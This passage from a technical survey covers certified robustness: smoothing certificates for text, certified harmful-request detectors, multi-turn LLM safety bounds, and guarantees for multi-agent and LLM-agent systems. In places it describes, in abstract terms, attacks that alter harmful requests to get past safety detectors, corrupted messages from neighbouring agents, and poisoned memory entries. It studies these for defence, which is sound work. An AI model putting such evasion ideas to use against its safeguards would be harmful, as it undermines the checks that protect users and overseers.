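The narrowest sets allow only synonym substitutions. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2020 method called SAFER with the first such certificates from smoothing. The noise replaces words with random synonyms from a list, and a certificate covers texts that can be produced with the same list. If ten words of a message have four listed synonyms each, the set contains almost ten million versions. But it excludes changes in word order and synonyms missing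 from the list, and it may include words that fit badly in context.

Other certificates allow any replacement but limit the number of replaced tokens. The noise can hide each token behind a blank with probability β. Suppose someone replaces d tokens. With probability β^d the noise hides all of them, and the original and the altered text then produce identical noisy copies. If the classifier chose A for a share p_A of the original's noisy copies, its share for the altered text is therefore at least

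p_A − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, this stays above one half for up to six replaced tokens, whatever the new tokens are. But the classifier has to decide from about one word in ten. The voting scheme for messages between agents, described earlier, uses the same idea with whole messages in place of tokens.

A limit on the number of replaced words handles insertions badly, because one extra word at the start moves every later word to a new position. Liu and colleagues cite Text-CRS, a 2024 method that covers inserted, deleted and reordered words. For text added at the end, a method called erase-and-check gives a detector a guarantee without using noise. The detector checks the full text and every version with up to d tokens cut from the end, and raises an alarm if it flags any of them. If someone has added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original, so a detector that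 flags the original will also raise an alarm for the longer text. If the detector doesn't flag the original, the longer text may still raise an alarm, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

One can also measure change in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens or whole passages. Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 formula work there unchanged. The certificate covers every point within the radius, but most of those points correspond to no text. If the radius around a token's embedding is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the certificate covers no replacement of that token. Distances between embeddings of whole sentences reflect meaning better, but the guarantee then relies on a second network to judge which sentences are similar. Liu and colleagues mention this kind of distance only as a possible extension, which would first need a suitable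 certificate for a single message.

### A certified detector

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues certify detectors, which are language models instructed to decide whether a request is harmful. They ran each detector on a million noisy copies of each of 50 short harmful requests and computed a bound with 99 percent confidence. The noise changed each token with probability 0.1, either by hiding it or by replacing it with a random token. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens when the noise hid tokens and 2.02 when it replaced them. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.82 and 1.54.

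These results depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector raises an alarm if the model flags at least 46 in a million noisy copies. With β = 0.1, the noise hides four altered tokens together in about 100 in a million copies, and five in about 10 in a million. If the model flags practically every copy of the original, hiding tokens can therefore guarantee an alarm after four changes but not after five. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six of their certificates with a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero.

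They chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but note that this gives no independent estimate of the false alarm rate. The threshold also means the detector needs a lot of computation. A request exactly at the threshold produces one flagged copy in about 22,000, so a vote among a few hundred copies can't reliably show which side of the threshold a request is on.

These requests leave little room for a radius above two tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that one could alter an average of 2.12 tokens before a request might lose its harmful meaning. A detector with a much larger radius would also flag requests that had become harmless. The certificates fall further short of this limit for longer texts. Repeating each request five times raised the estimated limit to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.6 to 6.8 tokens with the noise probability raised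 to 0.25.

### Conversations with several turns

Small changes can accumulate over a conversation. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, the simplest lower bound on the probability that it stays safe for all k turns is p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound exists without further assumptions.

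Their own method, from August 2026, sorts conversations into four clusters by embedding similarity. It estimates how likely the model is to stay safe within each cluster and when moving between clusters, then takes its bound from the least favourable route through them. The bound is meant to hold against someone who sees the conversation so far and alters each message by up to five characters. The table compares the bound with the share of test conversations that stayed safe under such alterations, judged by a list of refusal phrases and unsafe keywords.

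| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

These bounds are better described as estimates, although Liu and colleagues call them certified. The theorem requires the lowest probability of staying safe over every possible state of the conversation and every permitted message. Liu and colleagues estimate this minimum from 100 samples per cluster, which can easily miss the worst case. Cohen and colleagues use samples only to estimate an average at one input, and their proof then covers the neighbouring inputs.

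The problem appears in the published numbers. Safety persistence is the probability that a conversation stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. It can't exceed the probability of staying safe, yet for Llama-2-7B it is estimated at 0.79 and the probability of staying safe at 0.78. The final formula also multiplies the bound from the clusters by a factor of at most 1, which can't raise it, but the reported result rises from 0.34 to 0.36. Observed safety was higher than the bound in every test, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the bound holds.

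### Random changes instead of the worst one

All these guarantees are meant to cover the most harmful change in a set. A weaker kind covers most of the changes that some random process produces. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, give a simple rule for comparing the correct class with one other class. Draw N random perturbations, and check that the correct class scores at least as high as the other every time. If

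N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + 1)

then the other class overtakes it with probability at most ε, and this conclusion is wrong with probability at most δ. (Here ε and δ are probabilities, not sizes of perturbations.) For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, about 25,000 samples are enough, however large the network. If more than one perturbation in a thousand caused an error, 25,000 successes in a row would be almost impossible. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the rule certified noise up to almost 50 times as large as an earlier method for random noise did, because that method relied partly on worst-case bounds.

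Zhou and colleagues certify language models against random changes that preserve the meaning of a prompt, such as typing errors, markup and different formatting. These changes shift the model's margin by an amount that varies around an average. A standard inequality implies that the shift is more than 3.2 standard deviations from its average at most 10 percent of the time. So if the original margin is larger than the average reduction plus 3.2 standard deviations, the model must answer at least 90 percent of the altered prompts correctly.

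At first, few prompts passed this test for changes of format. The certified share was 7.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B and 9.4 percent for Qwen-3-8B. After the researchers subtracted an estimate of the average shift, this time adjusted to each input, the shares rose to 17.4, 36.4 and 55.7 percent. For changes to the text itself, Qwen's share rose from 32.4 to 63.8 percent. In further tests, the models answered almost all altered versions of certified prompts correctly. The correction usually reduced accuracy somewhat on unaltered prompts. In all the tasks, the first generated token determined the answer.

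This kind of guarantee seems to suit ordinary interaction better than a worst-case guarantee. An operator could collect a neighbouring agent's messages, or have a model paraphrase them, and count how often the receiving agent's decision changes. This would cover rewordings that any limit on token or character changes would exclude. But the guarantee holds only while new messages come from the same distribution as the samples, so it may fail if the neighbour changes its behaviour.

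### One label or a whole passage

The certificates for text described here apply to yes-or-no judgements or choices among a few labels. Smoothing relies on a majority among the model's outputs for noisy copies of a prompt. Those outputs can easily match when there are only two labels, but they will rarely match when each is a whole passage. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 10⁴⁷⁰ passages of 100 tokens, and many of them may be equally good answers.

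Certifying each token separately doesn't solve the problem, because one changed token alters the input for all later tokens and invalidates the proof for the rest of the passage. If each of 200 tokens had a guaranteed 99 percent chance of staying the same, regardless of how the noise affected the others, the guaranteed chance of the whole passage staying the same would be only 13 percent.

Chen and colleagues describe a way to reduce a generated passage to a single decision. A judge marks each passage as acceptable or not, and the certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of an acceptable one. The guarantee therefore depends on how reliable the judge is, and the exact wording may still vary. They expect such certificates to be difficult in practice, and the formula for hidden tokens shows why. A detector can work with a threshold of 46 in a million, but a useful guarantee for a passage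 might require a lower bound of 90 percent. After one altered token, the bound from the formula is at most β, so the noise would have to hide at least nine tokens in ten, which would leave few prompts answerable.

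## Guarantees for agents that act over time and together

A robustness certificate covers one decision by one network. An agent makes many decisions in sequence, and each can change what the agent and its neighbours observe next. Certificates for single decisions can still cover a whole group, but only under conditions that often fail when agents interact.

### From one decision to a whole run

Suppose several agents work in an environment without randomness, and each picks its output from a finite set, such as five moves or ten messages. An engineer records one undisturbed run and obtains a certificate for every agent at every input in it. The same run then takes place with an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a neighbour outside the group that moves slightly differently. If the disturbance never shifts an agent's input by more than the certified radius at that step, every output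 stays the same. The proof is by induction:

1. At the first step, each input differs from the recorded one only by the disturbance. The difference is within the certified radius, so every agent chooses its recorded output.
2. Suppose all outputs up to step t match the recording. The agents have then affected the environment and one another exactly as before. Their inputs at step t + 1 can differ from the recorded ones only because of the outside disturbance, including any effects of it that persist in the environment.
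3. By assumption, this difference is again within every agent's radius, so all outputs at step t + 1 match as well.

The agents add nothing to disturbances this small (in feedback terms, each has a gain of zero), so the engineer only has to follow the outside disturbance through the environment. If an agent has a memory, the memory's contents count as part of the input, because a disturbance can change them without changing the output.

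The argument fails if the disturbance accumulates. Suppose every radius is 0.05 and a steady wind pushes one agent 0.01 further off course at each step. After five steps the shift is 0.05, and from the sixth step on no certificate covers it. The certificate guarantees that the agent doesn't react to small shifts, so it doesn't steer back and the drift grows. If the environment removed a fifth of the accumulated shift before each new push, the total would always stay below 0.05.

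A single uncertified step can also invalidate the argument. If an agent is nearly indifferent between two moves, it may go 0.1 to the right instead of 0.1 to the left. Its neighbours then see it 0.2 away from its recorded position, which is four times the radius in this example. After that, the group may follow a different run, for which the engineer has no certificates.

Replacing one message with another often changes a network's input by more than any useful certified radius. Suppose a network receives one of ten possible messages as nine zeros and a single 1. Replacing the message changes two of these numbers by 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.41. Certified agents keep sending their recorded messages when the disturbance is within their certified radius, but a radius of 0.05 does not cover a changed message from a neighbour.

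### Certificates that can be wrong

Each certificate from randomised smoothing has a small probability of being false. Suppose 3 agents act for 20 steps, and each of the 60 certificates is false with probability at most 0.001. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 60 × 0.001 = 0.06. The joint guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 94 percent, even if the errors are related. If the errors were independent, the bound would be only slightly higher, at 0.999⁶⁰, or 94.2 percent.

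For 10 agents over 1,000 steps, the same sum of failure probabilities is 10, so it guarantees nothing. A joint guarantee of 95 percent would require each of the 10,000 certificates to fail with a probability of at most 0.000005. When the votes are unanimous, a certificate with this limit needs less than twice as many samples as one with a limit of 0.001 for the same radius, but all 10,000 must be computed. Any chance that a vote during the run gives the wrong answer also adds to the sum.

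Another approach is to certify the total reward of an episode instead of every action. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) does this for a single agent by adding noise to each observation. The attacker has a budget for the whole episode, measured in the ℓ2 norm, and can save it for critical moments. Shifting the observation by 0.02 at each of 100 steps uses as much of the budget as shifting it by 0.2 once.

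The usual smoothing proof doesn't apply directly because each perturbation may depend on earlier states and actions, so the disturbed observations no longer follow a simple normal distribution (*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Kumar and colleagues prove that this dependence doesn't weaken the guarantee, and that the smoothing formula applies with the total budget in place of a single perturbation. For example, with noise of σ = 0.5, an agent that wins 90 percent of rounds is guaranteed to win at least 75 percent against any attacker with a budget of 0.3. In tests on four simple games, the agents did much better under attack than guaranteed.

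A guarantee of reward suits interaction better than a guarantee of unchanged actions, because it lets agents respond to one another. But a neighbour that behaves slightly differently at every step quickly uses up the perturbation budget. For example, a shift of 0.1 at each of 200 steps has a total L2 norm of 1.41. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that the certified reward falls rapidly to zero as the certified radius grows, and proposes training policies to slow this decline.

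### Acting on uncertain observations

An agent has to act even when its preferred action isn't robust. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) proposes a method for this called CARRL, mainly for agents whose network estimates the future reward of each available action. Noise or an attacker may have altered the state the agent observes, but only up to a known limit. This limit can differ between inputs, since a sensor may measure speed more accurately than position.

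CARRL uses linear relaxation to compute a lower bound on each action's estimated reward over all states within the limit. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose the network estimates a reward of 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right at the observed state. Within the limit of error, the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.9 for left and from 0.5 to 0.7 for right. An ordinary agent would go left, but one with CARRL goes right because the lower bound of 0.5 is higher than 0.2.

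The certificate guarantees that this choice is at most 0.4 worse than the best action for the true state. That limit is the highest upper bound of any action (0.9) minus the lower bound of the chosen one (0.5). The guarantee applies to the network's own estimates of reward, which Everett and colleagues assume training has made correct.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, an ordinary agent reached the maximum reward of 200 without interference but only 105 under an attack of size 0.075. CARRL restored the full 200 when it allowed for errors of up to 0.1. Computing the bounds took 0.68 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.24 for the network alone. Allowing for too much error makes the agent overcautious. In a collision-avoidance test, an agent that allowed for very large errors ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

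For normally distributed sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a limit of two standard deviations, which gives 95 percent confidence for one reading, but the chance that 20 independent readings all stay within the limit is 36 percent.

CARRL also reduced collisions in tests against an agent that actively tried to cause them. Allowing for error in the other agent's position made the CARRL agent keep more distance. The certificate doesn't guarantee this benefit, because the observed position was accurate and only the other agent's later movements were unusual. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends this work to bounds on cumulative reward that give extra weight to bad outcomes, again for a single agent with perturbed observations.

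### Other agents' actions and messages

ROMAX, the training method described earlier, is closer to interaction because its worst case lets the other agents' actions vary, by at most 0.1 from the expected ones. If Q is an agent's estimated future reward and Q_low is the lower bound on it, Sun and colleagues train the agent to increase

(1 − κ)Q + κQ_low

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the worst case gets.

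Sun and colleagues tested ROMAX in a game in which three predators chase a faster prey. They trained both prey and predators with each of three methods, then matched them against each other. Prey trained with ROMAX lost an average of 0.39 points per step, compared with 0.68 for prey trained with the earlier worst-case method and 0.79 for prey trained without any worst case. Training took only 8 percent longer with the bounds than without them. When new predators were trained specifically to exploit the prey trained with ROMAX, its reward still fell, but less than with the other methods.

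ROMAX uses the bound during training and gives no certificate for the finished policy. Sun and colleagues suggest that ROMAX prepares agents for partners with very different behaviour. The experiments give some support for this, but the bound covers only actions close to the expected ones.

The voting defence for communicating agents, described earlier, provides a guarantee during use against an attacker who controls fewer than half of the messages an agent receives. In Sun and colleagues' food-collecting game, each of nine agents receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are corrupt, 13 pairs contain at least one of them, so an action with 14 or more votes has the support of at least one clean pair.

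An attack can still change the action. Suppose that of the 15 clean pairs, eight vote left and seven vote right. If the 13 corrupted pairs all vote right, the agent goes right with 20 votes, even if it would have gone left without the attack. The certificate is still valid, since some clean pairs also voted right. The action is guaranteed to stay the same against any two corrupted messages only if all 28 pairs agree before the attack, because with even one dissenting vote the attack could force a tie.

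For continuous actions, the median is guaranteed to lie between actions that clean pairs support. If these actions range from 40 to 50 miles per hour, the agent won't drive at 80. For discrete actions, the guarantee also covers reward. If the condition on votes holds at every step, the total reward can't fall below the worst that the policy would get from randomly chosen honest messages. When the agent checks every subset of messages, these guarantees involve no sampling error that could add up over time.

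In the food-collecting game and an inventory game with ten agents, defended agents earned about as much reward with one or two corrupted messages as they did without an attack. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that couldn't communicate. The attacks targeted one agent at a time, so the results don't show what happens when several agents receive corrupted messages and then influence one another.

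### Certifying a cooperative team

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) certify a team against small changes to its members' observations. They add noise to all the observations 10,000 times and count how often each agent chooses each action. These counts give each agent a certified radius, and the smallest is the team's radius at that step.

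The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of certificates grows. Mu and colleagues allow each certificate a 1 percent chance of error. Four agents over 20 steps need 80 certificates, so the error probabilities add up to 80 percent, which guarantees only a 20 percent chance that all the certificates are right. Allowing a smaller chance of error for each certificate would solve this, but more agents would fail the test.

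They instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of issued certificates that are false. This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of any error, and one false certificate is enough to break the induction. They also adjust each agent's test by how much its action affects the team's estimated reward, so an agent whose action matters less passes more easily. Because this adjustment is in units of reward, doubling all rewards could make an agent fail even though its network is no less robust.

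Agents that fail drop out of the certified set, so the team's radius applies only to the rest. A failed agent may have little effect on the reward at that step, but its changed action can still alter what its teammates observe at the next step.

Mu and colleagues use a tree search to bound the team's total reward. When an agent's most common action fails the test, the algorithm simulates both that action and the second most common one. It follows every resulting branch to the end, and the lowest total reward is the bound. Twenty such failures can produce about a million branches. If rewards are never negative, the algorithm can drop a branch once its reward exceeds the lowest total found so far.

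The table shows results for σ = 0.1, the highest noise level tested. VDN and QMIX are two standard ways to train a team of agents.

| Game and training method | Agents | Certified radius | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 2 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 2 | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch, VDN | 4 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Switch, QMIX | 4 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

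The bounds are almost equal to the rewards under attack, so they are nearly tight. But the radii are small, and the reward certified in the last row is poor. The search covers only changes to what agents observe. It simulates how teammates respond when one of them takes its second choice, but it doesn't allow a teammate to change its policy. Simulating these responses is still a real advance over certifying each agent separately.

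### Proving that agents never collide

A proof can also rule out a bad outcome without requiring agents' actions to stay the same. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, do this for collisions between moving agents with ReLU networks. They assume that each agent moves according to known linear equations and that errors in the measured state stay within a stated limit.

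ReBAR works backwards from a collision. For each pair of agents, it uses a mixed-integer solver to enclose all relative positions from which the two policies would lead to a collision at the next step. If all these positions are themselves collisions, a pair that starts apart can't collide at the next step or, by the same reasoning, at any later step. If every pair in a group passes this test and starts apart, no agents in the group will collide.

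This induction doesn't need a recorded run or unchanged actions. An agent may respond sharply to its neighbour as long as the response doesn't lead to a collision.

Dong and colleagues proved safety at all times for a pair of agents in which one stood still. They also tested two moving agents with networks trained to imitate a standard collision-avoidance algorithm. The analysis took 11 seconds and didn't prove the agents safe everywhere. Simulations confirmed that some starting positions led to collisions, although the networks imitated the algorithm closely on average. For such pairs, ReBAR can check during operation, in about 1.4 milliseconds, whether the next step is guaranteed to be collision-free.

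Dong and colleagues then analysed groups of up to ten agents, each with two hidden layers of 20 units. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair took about 320 seconds to analyse. That comes to four hours in sequence, or a little over five minutes if all pairs run in parallel. The test measured computing time. The agents had not learned to avoid one another, and the analysis did not prove the ten agents collision-free.

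Other methods work forwards, computing the range of possible states at each step, and their errors can grow quickly. Suppose an agent's position x starts between −1 and 1, and its network moves it by −0.5x each step, halving its distance from zero. An analysis that treats the position and the movement as unrelated adds their ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 after one step. After five steps, its range is about −7.6 to 7.6, while the true range is about −0.03 to 0.03.

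*Closing the Loop* (2026) reduces this error by tracking how each state depends on earlier ones. It also splits the range of starting states and analyses the parts separately, much like branch and bound for a single network. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis, but notes that highly precise methods still scale poorly. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers systems of several neural agents with memory in an uncertain environment. Its method can check properties that must hold over unlimited time, such as whether an agent always remains in a safe region.

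### Groups of language model agents

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to language model agents that try to agree on a number. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it after seeing its neighbours' numbers. Some neighbours may misreport their numbers by up to a stated amount, and the models may also make errors.

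Before each update, an agent runs its model several times with random noise added to the numbers, discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest. It also asks each neighbour to repeat its calculation with slightly altered inputs. This can expose random errors, but it would not detect a neighbour that gives consistent false answers.

The certified radius is an ℓ2 distance across all the numbers the agent uses, both its own and those its neighbours report. With σ = 0.1 and a 90 percent vote for one range of answers, the radius is 0.128. That range would remain the most likely if one neighbour misreported its number by just under 0.128, or if two misreported theirs by about 0.09 each.

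The radius doesn't cover a reworded message. If a neighbour writes "my position is now 0.4" instead of "position: 0.4", the numbers are identical and the perturbation has size zero, yet the model receives different tokens. The proof assumes that the text around the numbers stays the same, so it doesn't apply to the changes in wording that altered behaviour in experiments with language model agents.

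Even for numbers, the proof doesn't quite match the method. It shows which range of answers is the most likely, whereas the agents use a trimmed average, which may lie outside that range. Hu and colleagues also claim that a perturbation shrinks as it passes from agent to agent. According to their approximate formula, an agent with certified radius r multiplies it by

1 − Φ(r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At r = 0 this is one half, so an agent with no certified robustness at all would still halve every perturbation. A certificate can't imply that, and Hu and colleagues don't prove the formula.

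The defence worked well in the paper's simulation of ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents in a ring. Misinformation changed the honest agents' final numbers by an average of 0.125 without the defence and 0.013 with it. The paper reports no certified radii for this test, so the result supports noisy averaging as a practical defence but gives little evidence of how strong the guarantee is.

Counting changed items seems more suitable for text than measuring distance. *SMSR* (2026) does this for agents that store text in a lasting memory and retrieve the entries most similar to a new request. Its certificate limits how many of the retrieved candidates an attacker controls but not what they contain, so a reworded entry counts as one change. But if the memory only grows, an agent that keeps adding altered entries could eventually exceed any fixed limit. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026)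 reviews a related approach, in which groups of language models use voting protocols that tolerate some faulty members.

### How large a group can be

The largest groups of neural agents in these studies have ten members, and the guarantees for them are limited. In the inventory game by Sun and colleagues, the theory protects each agent against two corrupted messages out of nine, but the agent's action may still change. Dong and colleagues analysed ten agents without proving them safe. Mu and colleagues tested their method on a traffic game with ten agents, but their main reward bounds are for two and four agents. Hu and colleagues simulated ten language model agents, and their proof covers one agent's decision at a time.

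Verifying larger groups of agents is fundamentally difficult. In *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros (2023) reports that no algorithm can always determine whether a group of neural agents will ever reach a given state. The problem is solvable for a fixed number of steps, but it requires a very large amount of computation in the worst case, and Kouvaros calls scalability the main obstacle.

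For agents without neural networks, some proofs cover groups of any size. If all agents follow the same rules, there is sometimes a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more can't change whether a property holds. A property that holds for every group up to the cutoff then holds for all larger groups too. Kouvaros and a colleague used this to verify the rules by which robot swarms gather or forage, for any number of robots. Kouvaros lists extending such results to agents with neural networks as future work.

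*Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) handles another source of exponential growth, the number of joint states. Ten agents with 100 possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, too many to list. The method stores its calculations in a form whose memory use grows in proportion to the number of agents, and it still gives a lower bound on the probability that the group achieves its goal. But it designs new controllers instead of checking existing neural policies, and it assumes that no agent's state directly affects how another agent's state changes.

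## Is it worth certifying small, norm-bounded changes?

Certificates cover only changes up to a chosen size, and certified networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. In a 2023 position paper, Mangal and colleagues defended research on certification. They discussed why robustness matters, why researchers should study norm-bounded changes when real changes are more varied, and why proof is better than testing. Darius and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that small input changes can have big effects.

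### The case for small changes and for proof

The most familiar reason to care about robustness is security. Patterned eyeglasses can fool face recognition, and patches on a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. Mangal and colleagues also argue that fragility is a sign of bad reasoning. A classifier might label a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. Tennis balls may go with dogs in the training data, but no person would use one to tell a cat from a dog. An adversarial perturbation exposes a similar fault, since a pattern that means nothing to people changes the answer. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues complicates this argument, because some of those patterns do predict the labels of real images.

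The paper concedes that the norm-bounded attacker is unrealistic in two ways. Real attackers don't have to stay within ε, and they rarely control every number in the input. Its main reply is that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. Its other replies are more practical:

- Methods for norm-bounded changes can often be adapted. A rotated image is far from the original under any usual norm, but the angle of rotation is a single number that a certifier can bound.
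- Nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) points out that for many tasks nobody can write down what correct behaviour is, whereas local robustness is always well defined. That explains why researchers study local robustness so much, but it doesn't show that it is the property users need.

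The argument for proving robustness is that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that passed earlier tests, whereas a valid proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Three uses of certification and two theorems

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses of certification. During training, a penalty favours weights that are easy to certify. Before deployment, a certifier measures verified robust accuracy on test data. After deployment, it can check each prediction as the network makes it. They consider training the most important use, because networks trained without regard to certification are hard to certify. In one competition they cite, the best tools needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80 percent of the cases for a small network.

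Their first theorem concerns the measurement before deployment. For any attacker who changes each input by at most ε,

verified robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

An input counts towards verified robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no perturbation up to ε changes its answer. If the perturbation doesn't change the correct label either, the network is still right after the attack, so the attacker can cause errors only on the remaining inputs.

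This assumes that natural inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, a property called separability, and that the correct label stays the same within ε of every natural input. The test data must also represent the inputs the network will receive in use. With 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that the measured share is at most 1.2 percentage points too high.

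The second theorem concerns a model that answers only when it can certify its answer at ε, and otherwise abstains. If it answers, no attacker limited to ε has changed that answer, because the original input lies within ε of the one the model received, and the certificate guarantees the same answer everywhere within that distance. The theorem assumes nothing about separability. But if the model was wrong about the original input, it can still give the same wrong answer with a valid certificate.

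### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Some earlier theoretical work found an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. Mangal and colleagues reply that an influential example used data in which inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust. If the data are separable, the conflict disappears in principle.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a classifier can be both accurate and robust to small changes if the classes are far enough apart. The proof uses a classifier that measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class, then chooses the class with the smallest distance. Suppose members of different classes are at least 2ε apart. If someone moves a member of class A by less than ε, it is still less than ε from A and more than ε from every other class,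 so the classifier still labels it correctly.

In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023), Leino, who also co-wrote the position paper, adds that such a classifier can be easy to certify. Leino considers functions whose margin is proportional to the distance from the decision boundary. Dividing the margin by the constant of proportionality gives that distance exactly, so the simplest Lipschitz check certifies every robust input.

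These results show that a suitable function exists, but they don't provide a way to learn it. The nearest-class rule requires every possible member of every class, including inputs nobody has collected. A network has to learn the boundary from examples, and ordinary networks have difficulty representing the ideal function even when the boundary is known.

Leino shows this with a boundary that has a corner. Suppose the answer is "no" when two inputs are both negative and "yes" otherwise. The function max(x1, x2) has the right sign and a Lipschitz constant of 1. At (0.3, 0.3) its value is 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), which is 0.42 away. With 100 inputs, all equal to 0.3, the true distance would be ten times the certified radius.

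A network made of linear pieces needs many more pieces to round off its scores near the corner. In Leino's test, two hidden units were enough to draw the ideal boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. Training also doesn't push the network to round off corners that aren't close to any training example, so a network may be robust at a new input without being able to certify it. Leino suggests using smooth units instead of ReLUs and similar units.

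The amount of training data also limits robust classification, as Prach and Lampert stress in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

Datasets aren't always separable. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 tabular datasets and found that eight were fully separated. The other five contained nearly identical records with different labels, and in the worst case only 68 percent of the records were separated. After the researchers removed up to 17 percent of the records, eleven of the datasets had gaps of at least 0.00001, but that threshold is too small to show that a useful certificate is possible.

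For agents that move, separability usually fails. A neighbour can be anywhere on the plane, including close to a line where the right action changes, whereas there may be a clear gap between pictures of pandas and pictures of gibbons. Even a policy that is always correct fails local robustness near such a line, as in the earlier example of points in a cube. The loss in performance from making the policy robust may be small if the two actions are almost equally good there, but the theoretical result that robustness need not reduce accuracy doesn't apply.

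### Can a certified input be an attack?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) challenges this view most directly. It argues that certification may amount to "security theater", because an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate. So someone who sees a certified prediction can't tell whether the input is clean.

This is consistent with the second theorem because the two claims rest on different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose a classifier answers A for numbers below 0 and B for numbers above 0, and certifies at ε = 0.25. An attacker who moves an input from −0.1 to 0.4 changes the answer to B, and the classifier certifies that answer because the new input is more than 0.25 from the boundary. The theorem still holds because the attacker moved the input by 0.5, twice the permitted amount. An attacker limited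 to 0.25 could only reach 0.15, where the classifier would abstain.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker is limited to ε, but they object that defenders rarely know that it is. They also point out that an attacker can use a certified radius to rule out the region where no adversarial example exists and search elsewhere, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted people.

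They also consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, and answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards. That is plausible, but they report no study of how users of certified models behave. This risk is a good reason to describe certificates carefully, but a weaker reason to stop using them.

The choice of norm can also be misleading. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate under one norm may cover much less under another, though the difference is far smaller for an agent with eighteen inputs than for an image classifier with thousands.

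### When a model abstains

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker can exploit abstention by pushing an input slightly towards the decision boundary, so that the model stops answering. To prevent this, the original input needs a certified radius of 2ε, so that a radius of at least ε remains after a push of size ε. Classes would then have to be 4ε apart instead of 2ε.

Having a model abstain when it can't certify its answer can greatly reduce the share of correct answers it is guaranteed to give under attack. The best CIFAR-10 model by Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, has a verified robust accuracy of 81.7 percent at 36/255 and 68.6 percent at twice that size. If the model always answers, an attacker limited to 36/255 can't push its accuracy below 81.7 percent. If it abstains whenever it can't certify its answer at 36/255, the guaranteed share of correct answers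 under the same attack falls to 68.6 percent, but the attacker can no longer make it give a wrong answer on an input it originally got right.

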